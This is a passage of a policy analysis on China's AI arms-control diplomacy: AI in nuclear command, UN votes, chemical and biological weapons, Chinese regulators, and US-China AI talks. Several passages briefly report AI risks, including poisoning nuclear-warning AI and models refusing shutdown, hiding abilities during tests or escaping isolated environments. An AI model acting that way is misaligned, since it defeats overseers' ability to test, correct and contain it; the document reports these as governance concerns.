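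Xi Jinping gave China's answer himself when he met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that military AI called for prudence and responsibility. The arms-control consultations were still suspended at the time. Sun's department may have helped prepare the wording, but no known document records who drafted it.

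Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear force also depends on a large set of systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), that watch for attacks, help with planning and decisions, manage the forces and carry orders to them. A military could let AI study the radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and rank the possible responses, and it would still comply with their statement as long as a person gave the order.

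Much of the danger lies in those earlier steps. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may still raise a false alarm in real use. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. AI produces answers quickly, which can leave less time for thought and diplomacy, and officers under pressure may trust an answer because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. These problems would matter most to a country that planned to launch on warning, because its leaders would have only minutes to decide.

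Britain and France make a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, so their promise also covers the information that leaders receive. The American and Chinese sentence also does not define human control, provide a way to check compliance, or set out a next step. As a political statement, it has no legal force.

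*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun Chenghao, 2026), an article from Tsinghua University, suggests that China and the US encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and promote it together at the UN. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons, starting in Track 2 talks. The article also proposes that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and look for the risks in each. This would begin to address the stages before the final decision, which the principle does not cover.

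The same article calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both sides should also consider AI's possible benefits there. Because nuclear forces are so secret and trust is so low, it advises against rushing into substantive military talks. It was written by a Chinese expert who is not an official, so it is evidence of what one expert finds feasible, not of what the ministry would accept.

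### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

Mexico had already tried to take the principle to the UN in 2025, when it proposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

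No state with nuclear weapons supported the text. China abstained, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

The committee probably voted on 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that it dealt with at least one other nuclear text that day. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, but the UN transcript has delegates explaining their votes on the morning of 3 November.

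The full text is in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly does four things:

- It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI.
- It urges nuclear states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which governments would work out in existing disarmament bodies.
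- It puts the subject on its provisional agenda for 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding. Its preamble quotes what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima and urges other countries to make similar declarations. Still, a year after Lima, the United States voted against the resolution and China did not vote for it.

Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but those powers did not all give the same reason, so China's objection is not entirely clear. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France said the text left out the benefits AI could bring to NC3.

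Two parts of the resolution fit badly with positions that China is known to hold. Publishing a policy on nuclear command is a form of transparency, which China wants to keep voluntary. The demand for human control covers all of NC3, which goes well beyond what Xi had agreed to. These points may have decided China's vote, but that is only an inference. Pakistan, which also abstained, publicly made a similar argument, saying that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

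A state can abstain and still be fairly sympathetic to a text. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not explain what human control means for nuclear weapons or how follow-up work should proceed. Egypt regretted that the drafters had given up much of their ambition to reach agreement, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back" anyway.

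A broader resolution on military AI divided Beijing and Washington more clearly. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. Washington had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time, Klare reports, the American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. The Americans had already told the committee that attempts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive", according to *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025).

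China and the United States are closer on how broad the rules should be. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, both insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, according to a 2026 yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin. Most states wanted to drop the word, partly because it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. China then abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons, while the United States voted against it.

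These votes make a joint US-Chinese initiative at the UN look unlikely for now. Chinese diplomats want the UN to be the main forum for AI rules, and the Trump administration has rejected that idea. The two governments could more easily take a further step on AI and nuclear weapons directly with each other, as they did in Lima.

### What China's diplomats have said about AI and nuclear weapons since

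In public, the department has mostly discussed nuclear weapons and AI separately. Sun's October 2025 speech covered nuclear weapons under one heading and AI under another, along with outer space and cyber issues. He said these technologies were becoming important for international security and lacked rules, and he called for progress in the UN's discussions of military AI. He did not mention AI in nuclear command.

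Shen came closer to making the connection that month. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, on other disarmament measures, Shen (2025) said that military AI could have far-reaching effects on strategic security and that regulating it would help to maintain "global strategic stability", a phrase diplomats use mainly for the balance between nuclear powers. The rest of the passage, though, sets out general principles such as prudence, putting people first and multilateral consultation.

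At the nuclear review conference six months later, neither Sun nor the Chinese delegation in the committee on disarmament mentioned AI. Sun spent much of his speech on American missile defences, attacks on nuclear facilities under international safeguards, and what he described as Japan's nuclear ambitions. China passed up an obvious occasion to promote what Xi had agreed to in Lima, though Sun's silence on AI does not prove that his department neglects the subject.

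According to Fudan University, Shen told the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026 that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. This statement is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers more than nuclear weapons and more than the decision to use them. But the word "relevant" lets China choose which systems it means, and software that only analyses warnings may not count as a weapon system.

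An American negotiator can therefore rely on one sentence from Xi and several broad statements from his diplomats. Sun's department would be the natural one to make these statements more precise, but so far this is a guess based on its responsibility for both nuclear policy and AI. No public record shows Chinese arms-control officials discussing AI in nuclear command in any detail with American officials.

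### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check that member states comply. AI software that searches for useful new molecules can also search for poisonous ones, but similar tools could help laboratories and governments apply the ban.

In October 2024, the Chinese delegation to the OPCW called AI both a great opportunity and a great challenge for the world in its statement *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*. It said China would send people to a conference on AI in Morocco later that month, its first time taking part in an OPCW activity of this kind. The head of the OPCW had recently visited an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he discussed with Chinese experts how AI could help develop compounds and carry out the convention.

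Most of that statement was about capacity building. The delegation recalled that the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject in July 2024, with 143 countries as co-sponsors. It mentioned the misuse of AI once, in general terms, and did not describe how AI could be misused in chemistry.

The Shanghai course came next. In early 2025 the delegation invited OPCW members to a course from 17 to 20 June, which the Chinese government would run with the organisation's staff. Its theme was "AI for good, shared future", with a subtitle on how AI could help to implement the convention. The plan combined training in professional skills with discussion of three topics, as the Chinese delegation to the OPCW set out in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第108届执理会议题8“新兴技术”下的发言*:

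- the present state of AI governance and where it is heading
- the uses of AI in chemical research and the chemical industry
- the ways in which AI can help countries meet their obligations under the convention

Thirty-nine trainees from 28 countries attended the course. In October 2025, the Chinese delegation to the OPCW said in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言* that the course had let them learn about AI in chemistry and exchange experience of developing and governing AI. OPCW staff had published a report on the results a month earlier, with recommendations for further work on AI governance.

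It is less clear whether the trainees discussed misuse. When the delegation announced the course, it also called for joint efforts to prevent the malicious use of AI, but did not list this as a planned topic. A session on AI governance could well have covered it. The October statement did not mention misuse, and warned that a few rich countries must not monopolise AI. China's own account thus documents a course on using AI in chemistry and on governing it, but does not show that anyone taught officials how to stop a model from helping someone make a nerve agent.

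Shen was a little more direct about risk that October in a speech on chemical and biological weapons, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (2025). He said China supported "actively addressing the challenges" of technologies such as AI and wanted better security governance for chemical weapons under the new conditions. He also mentioned the Shanghai course and offered to help more developing countries.

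The OPCW is a practical place for China and the United States to discuss AI. Both countries are members, and China has welcomed the organisation's working group of experts on AI. Chinese and American specialists could discuss there how to keep dangerous chemical knowledge out of an AI system's answers, without first having to agree on anything about nuclear weapons. The Shanghai course suggests that China is willing to work with the OPCW on AI, although a course for developing countries is much easier than an exchange with a rival.

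The United States and China would probably disagree more if an attack had already happened. In December 2024 China was one of nine countries that voted against the General Assembly's text on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 161 countries supported. Among other things, the text condemned the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the use of chemical weapons in Syria, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Shen later said that the OPCW should not try to identify those responsible for attacks if doing so goes beyond its mandate. The two countries could cooperate to prevent the misuse of AI without settling that dispute, but it would come up in any joint inquiry into an attack planned with AI.

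China also has a grievance against Japan, which left chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War and, Shen said, has missed four deadlines for destroying them. He devotes as much of his speech to this as to AI.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. Sun told the First Committee in October 2025 that China favoured negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification. Shen called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust, and he supported the Brazil-chaired working group that is looking for ways to strengthen the convention.

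American governments have been more doubtful about verification. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk. In September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. China's wish for verification and Trump's interest in using AI for it could give the two governments something to discuss. They would still have to agree on what the system would examine and who would run it. China also wants a treaty, which Trump did not offer.

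China's best-known contribution to this field is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct, a set of rules for scientists from July 2021. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University in the United States developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The guidelines set out principles on matters such as responsible research, training and publishing results, which universities, laboratories and professional bodies can build into their own codes. Shen encouraged everyone concerned to adopt them voluntarily.

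The guidelines are relevant to AI because Chinese and American experts wrote them together and addressed them to researchers. Developers of biological AI tools could work out a similar code without waiting for their governments to agree on a treaty, though China has not proposed this. The guidelines appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and a voluntary code would do little to stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

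China has also organised practical training, including the Guangzhou workshop listed among the department's activities, which it co-hosted with Malaysia in November 2025 with support from the UN's disarmament office. The workshop covered carrying out the convention in Southeast Asia, biosafety (preventing accidents with dangerous organisms) and biosecurity (keeping those organisms from people who would misuse them).

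China's arms-control diplomats have no known public position on AI-aided design of biological weapons. Shen's speech warned that the risks of misusing biotechnology "should not be overlooked", but he brought up AI only when he turned to chemical weapons. Sun's remarks the same month on preventing the abuse of emerging technologies were too general to establish a position on AI-aided design.

Other Chinese sources have been more specific. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which did not come from the Foreign Ministry, covers biological misuse. Sun Chenghao's article on cooperation with the United States lists biosecurity risks from AI, and the help AI could give terrorists, among the dangers that neither country can deal with alone. The arms-control diplomats probably share these concerns, but so far that is an inference from their department's duties.

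### Peaceful use and verification

In nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, Chinese diplomats put great weight on the right to use the underlying science for peaceful purposes. Arms-control treaties usually let countries keep that right when they give up a weapon or accept limits on it. China's emphasis on the right helps to explain the department's AI work. At the nuclear review conference, Sun called for "atoms for Global South", meaning more help for developing countries with nuclear energy. Shen referred to the articles on peaceful cooperation in the chemical and biological conventions.

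The idea of pairing restrictions with technical help comes from arms control, so the department's AI training courses have a precedent older than its cyber diplomacy. At the OPCW, Chinese diplomats applied this idea to AI almost unchanged.

The same idea gives China an argument against American controls on advanced chips. China sponsors a resolution on peaceful uses that the General Assembly has adopted three times, and Shen said that it urges countries to lift excessive export controls. In October 2025 Sun called for removing man-made barriers to technology and objected to stretching the concept of national security too far. If Sun's department took part in AI talks, its diplomats could raise chips as a question of arms-control principle, though there is no evidence that they have done so with American officials.

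The department's views on verification are harder to apply to AI because they vary by weapon. Chinese diplomats want binding checks on biological weapons, take part in reforming chemical weapons inspections, and accept only voluntary openness about nuclear weapons. China says it has no biological weapons, so it should have little to lose from inspections, but it has a nuclear force to protect. By that logic, Chinese diplomats would be most guarded about military AI and could be more open about keeping civilian models from helping terrorists.

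## Who else in Beijing decides on AI?

China's Foreign Ministry can propose AI rules to other countries, but it has little power over the companies, laboratories and armed forces that would have to follow them. Eight other bodies hold most of that power, and they answer to different leaders in the Communist Party. The table draws mainly on profiles in Asia Society's June 2026 briefing.

| Body | What it can do about AI | Who is above it |
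|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Clear or block AI services, require security assessments | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, where Cai Qi holds a post |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Set industrial policy and technical standards | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Plan computing infrastructure, steer investment, lead security reviews of foreign takeovers | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, though Vice Premier He Lifeng also has influence there |
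| Ministry of Science and Technology | Fund research and set research policy | Ding Xuexiang, through the Central Science and Technology Commission |
| Ministry of Commerce | License or ban exports of technology | He Lifeng, who also oversees trade talks with the United States |
| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Enforce network-security rules, investigate cybercrime | The Party's security bodies |
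| Ministry of State Security (the intelligence service) | Collect intelligence and act on threats to the state | The Party's security bodies |
| People's Liberation Army | Develop and use military AI | Central Military Commission |

The Cyberspace Administration is the most powerful regulator on this list. Companies register their generative AI services with it, and developers of large foundation models, which many other products run on, must undergo a security assessment. Its director since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. His two posts fit the finding in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

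Cai Qi ranks fifth on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, and is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Asia Society expects his position to help the Cyberspace Administration's warnings about AI reach the top leaders quickly. The Department of Arms Control has to go through Wang Yi to reach them, and he belongs to the larger Politburo but not its Standing Committee.

The planning commission showed its power in the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Manus had moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the planning commission then led a security review, and the deal was called off, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

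In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* counts 23 that concern AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at attacking computer systems, escaping test environments or copying itself, unless the technology is already public. Exporting frontier models would require a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but companies had to start registering such exports at once.

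The police supervise the security of companies' networks through a system of graded protection, and they increasingly deal with weaknesses in AI systems. The head of the intelligence service, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up soon. Because Chen sees American models as a threat, he may support talks about them, but he is likely to be wary of letting Americans examine Chinese ones.

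The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own network. Since 2018, small "rapid response groups" under the Central Military Commission have looked for useful breakthroughs in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, and put the companies behind them in touch with military users. The groups' reports go up the military chain without passing through any civilian ministry, so the army has its own view of frontier AI.

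Several agencies usually issue major AI measures jointly. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a joint policy on AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and it gives users the final say over an agent's decisions. The Party's cyberspace office also co-issued MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set out how China should write AI standards. The Foreign Ministry did not issue the policy on agents or the draft export rules.

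### Other ministries also speak abroad

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. For the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special representative. Asia Society also names a vice minister of science and technology as representing China in Paris. So arms-control diplomats did not lead China's delegation at either summit. Part of the reason may be that Britain's technology ministry organised the Bletchley summit, and governments like to send counterparts of the host's officials.

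Science officials sometimes deliver the Foreign Ministry's message. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chen Jiachang, the vice minister of science and technology who attended the Group of Friends meeting in May 2026, praised global AI governance within the UN framework and said China had about 60 percent of the world's AI patents.

Diplomats present work by other bodies. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, which his department has no power to write. A month later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered questions about American fears of runaway AI by pointing to a new edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration had guided its drafting.

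### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework is not binding, but it is the nearest thing China has to an official list of the dangers of frontier AI. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national computer network emergency response centre, released version 2.0 in September 2025. Experts from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it.

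Its section on weapons warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and over related capabilities. China Daily explained that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. The drafters feared that extremists and terrorists could obtain it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while preparing an answer. Sheehan and Singer report that one proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data.

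This remedy covers only part of the danger, because a model not trained on a dangerous paper could still find it in a search and explain it to the user. Developers would also need to check what the finished model can do. Version 2.0 recommends a safety assessment system for AI in general but does not specify who would run it.

Version 1.0, from September 2024, already covered loss of control over AI itself. It did not rule out that a future system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. It says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators should have circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations.

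The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, had no established definition for AI in Chinese literature, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The glossary distinguishes between a system that no longer follows its rules and people who can no longer manage the system. In version 2.0, the English phrase also covers the spread of weapons knowledge, and the May 2026 policy on agents uses "operational loss of control" for something much closer to a malfunction. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss loss of control but mean quite different problems.

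In September 2026, TC260 replaced version 2.0 with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which relies less on imagined futures. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems. It says self-improving AI could develop faster than humans can foresee or control, and it calls for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. Innovation remains the "first priority." The framework also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, so a Chinese negotiator could cite an official document when raising American chip controls in a discussion of AI safety.

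The framework seems to be aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that officials launched version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. But the first version says it was written to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and officials publish English translations of the framework. Diplomats can therefore use the text abroad, but domestic regulators decide its content.

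### The experts

China has no government institute whose main job is to test frontier models. Instead, it has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. CnAISDA was unveiled around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 and is backed by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. It does not test models itself, although several members do.

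*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the institute's emergence a "pivotal moment" but also sees substantial domestic challenges ahead. One of these could be competition. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a new China-led world AI body would replace the network as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. The evidence so far is mixed. Version 3.0 of the framework names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a platform for safety cooperation, but the Foreign Ministry has promoted that organisation mostly as a way to spread AI technology and services, and neither role amounts to testing models.

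Among CnAISDA's members, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has done some of the most relevant work. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has expertise, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, so including it in official talks would be awkward. A third centre, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its head, Zeng Yi, has served on the UN's advisory body on AI.

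These experts cannot give orders to companies, but some have gone further in joint statements than Chinese officials have. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua scientist, met foreign colleagues including Yoshua Bengio in London. They warned that groups with limited technical skills might within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states now use, and they urged governments to cooperate against this threat and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

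### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's main argument is that this gap, which also exists in Washington, and the lack of trust will both hold back US-China talks.

The briefing gives three kinds of evidence for China. The main agencies have overlapping mandates, and none specialises in evaluating frontier models. The technical institutes lack political authority, and they do not seem to have the links with biosecurity experts or the police that would let them test models under secret conditions. The Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outsiders such as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads and where Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is honorary dean. The briefing cites this dependence in arguing that the ministry lacks the expertise, rank and budget to direct the other agencies.

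The conclusion about the Foreign Ministry seems right. The argument about rank needs a small qualification, because Wang personally outranks most ministers, even if Sun's department does not. But the evidence is mostly about mandates and job titles. An example of diplomats promising something about AI and another agency refusing to carry it out would make the case stronger.

Whether China as a whole suffers from the gap is more debatable. Sheehan and Singer describe regulators and technical experts working closely together. TC260 gathers the experts, the Cyberspace Administration guides them, and the results can become binding standards much faster than in the United States. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days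 after version 2.0 came out, TC260 was looking for organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. A 2026 commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean outlet, goes further and describes a clear line from the Cyberspace Administration through TC260 and national standards down to individual companies.

That line exists on paper and shows how a standard is passed along, but not whether anyone at the top can judge a frontier model. Sheehan and Singer themselves call the science of measuring AI risks immature and think China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a technical institute that advises the industry and belongs to CnAISDA, wrote that safety testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods suited AI badly.

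Companies' disclosures also support the Asia Society's view. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6 percent, that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis also found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model just because it is powerful. Companies may have run tests in private, and the firm gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the numbers are better evidence about disclosure than about safety.

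Chinese regulators have nonetheless begun to address the risks of frontier AI. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started to build a benchmark to test AI models for problems including data leaks and false answers. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. A mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents is also in preparation.

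China will have a stronger reason to give an evaluator legal authority if the two ministries behind the draft export rules adopt them as written. The rules would ban the export of AI systems based on what they can do, including how often they succeed at writing and running malicious code. Officials cannot learn that from a company's registration form, so somebody would have to test the models or check the company's own tests. The two ministries are not known for doing either kind of work. The evaluator's purpose, however, would be to protect Chinese technology and state security.

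The gap therefore looks real but narrower than the Asia Society's briefing suggests. Chinese regulators have plenty of authority and can draw on capable experts, but they have not yet told any of those experts to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Following one promise through the system

Suppose China and the United States each promised to test frontier models for biological misuse before release. Chinese scholars have already suggested the subject. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists biological risks among the areas where neither country gains from ignoring the problem. China has made no such promise, so the steps below are inferred from each body's powers.

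Sun's department could help draft the promise, since it already handles the Biological Weapons Convention. Before the Foreign Ministry agreed to anything, it would need the consent of the Cyberspace Administration and probably of the planning commission and the ministries for industry and science. The planning commission might worry about delays to new models, and the intelligence service about what Americans could learn. If the agencies disagreed, the question would go up to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission or to Xi.

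Officials would then have to decide which models to test. The draft export rules offer a starting point, because they define a frontier model by any one of three thresholds:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computing work
- a size of at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking

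The choice of threshold would matter a great deal. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed two trillion parameters, none of them from DeepSeek or Z.ai. A promise that covered only the first threshold would not constrain China for now. The third would cover many more models, but rankings differ, and a company could not always know in advance where its model would rank.

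TC260 would be the obvious body to write the test. Its experts would need help from biologists, because a useful test involves prompting a model for dangerous information, and the questions and answers would have to stay secret. The Shanghai laboratory or another member of CnAISDA could run the test. This is where the lack of links between AI testers, biosecurity experts and the security services would cause the most delay.

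Someone would also have to make the test compulsory. The Cyberspace Administration could add it to the assessment that companies undergo before they launch an AI service. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run them, and a company can do that without launching a service. The commerce ministry's licences might cover these releases if it decides that putting weights online counts as an export. Its registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to such releases. The promise would probably not cover models that the army builds for itself, because they come under the Central Military Commission.

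Checking compliance would be harder still. Washington would want to see test results, which would show what China's best models can do. If American testers asked for a model's unpublished weights, the commerce ministry could treat the transfer as an export, and the intelligence service would surely want to be consulted. Chinese negotiators could more easily offer a description of the test and a statement that each model had passed.

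TC260 took about a year from the first framework to produce the labelling standards, which dealt with a much simpler task. An order from Xi could settle the arguments between ministries in days, but the laboratories would still need time to find biologists, build the test and learn whether it works.

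## Who has spoken for China in AI talks with the United States?

Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North American and Oceanian department, led the Chinese side in Geneva in May 2024, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it at the next known round, in New York in September 2026. Xi Jinping discussed AI with Donald Trump at three meetings in 2026. No public record shows anyone from the Department of Arms Control at any of these talks, but those records give little detail.

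The table leaves out what Joe Biden and Xi affirmed about nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024.

| Date and place | Chinese lead | American lead | Chinese bodies present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Yang Tao, Foreign Ministry (North American and Oceanian department) | Tarun Chhabra, White House; Seth Center, State Department | Foreign Ministry, science ministry, planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry (MIIT), office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Exchange of views, no agreement |
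| May 2026, Beijing summit | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | No known list | China announces a government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September 2026, New York | He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No known list | Agreement on a formal dialogue and an emergency line |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington summit | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | No known list | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
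| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen summit | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | No known list | Promise of more cooperation on AI; Bessent reports an understanding on military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 (planned) | Not announced | Not announced | No known list | No known report that the talks took place |

### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Afterwards each government published its own short summary, called a readout. Neither needed the other's consent for its text, so comparing the readouts can show what each wanted the public to notice.

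Yang, director-general of the Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired the talks with Center and Chhabra of the United States. Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy. Other American delegates came from the State and Commerce departments. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs translated it.

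Four of the five Chinese bodies from outside the Foreign Ministry make or carry out policy on civilian AI. The fifth is the Party office that Wang Yi directs, so his staff could follow the talks directly. The readout did not list the armed forces, the police, the intelligence service or the Ministry of Commerce. The American list did not include the Pentagon either. The delegations could discuss how each country regulates companies, but could probably do little more than state positions on military AI.

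It is unclear whether arms-control diplomats attended. The ministry listed the outside bodies that took part but named only Yang from its own team. Yang could have brought someone from Sun Xiaobo's department, and would have had good reason to, because that department was responsible for AI within the ministry. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a second report of the readout, gives the same list and adds no names. The evidence shows only that no arms-control diplomat led the delegation and that the ministry did not mention one.

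The Chinese side described the talks as in-depth, professional and constructive. It said AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it. It wanted a global framework and standards that most countries could accept. It also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions on Chinese AI.

The American side called the talks "candid and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the two readouts. The Americans said open channels on AI risk and safety were an important part of managing competition responsibly. They also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The readout gave no details, but Geopolitechs thinks they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Washington did not endorse the UN's leading role and preferred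 to speak of "global consensus" rather than rules or standards.

Neither government had led the public to expect much from the talks. American officials told reporters beforehand that they did not expect concrete agreements, and one said that China's use of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Lü Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that such remarks showed American hardliners would not change their attitude.

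Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, have claimed that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent diplomats concerned with export controls. The claim fits the choice of chairs fairly well, since Center and Chhabra both worked on technology policy, whereas Yang handled relations with a group of countries. It also fits China's complaint about American restrictions.

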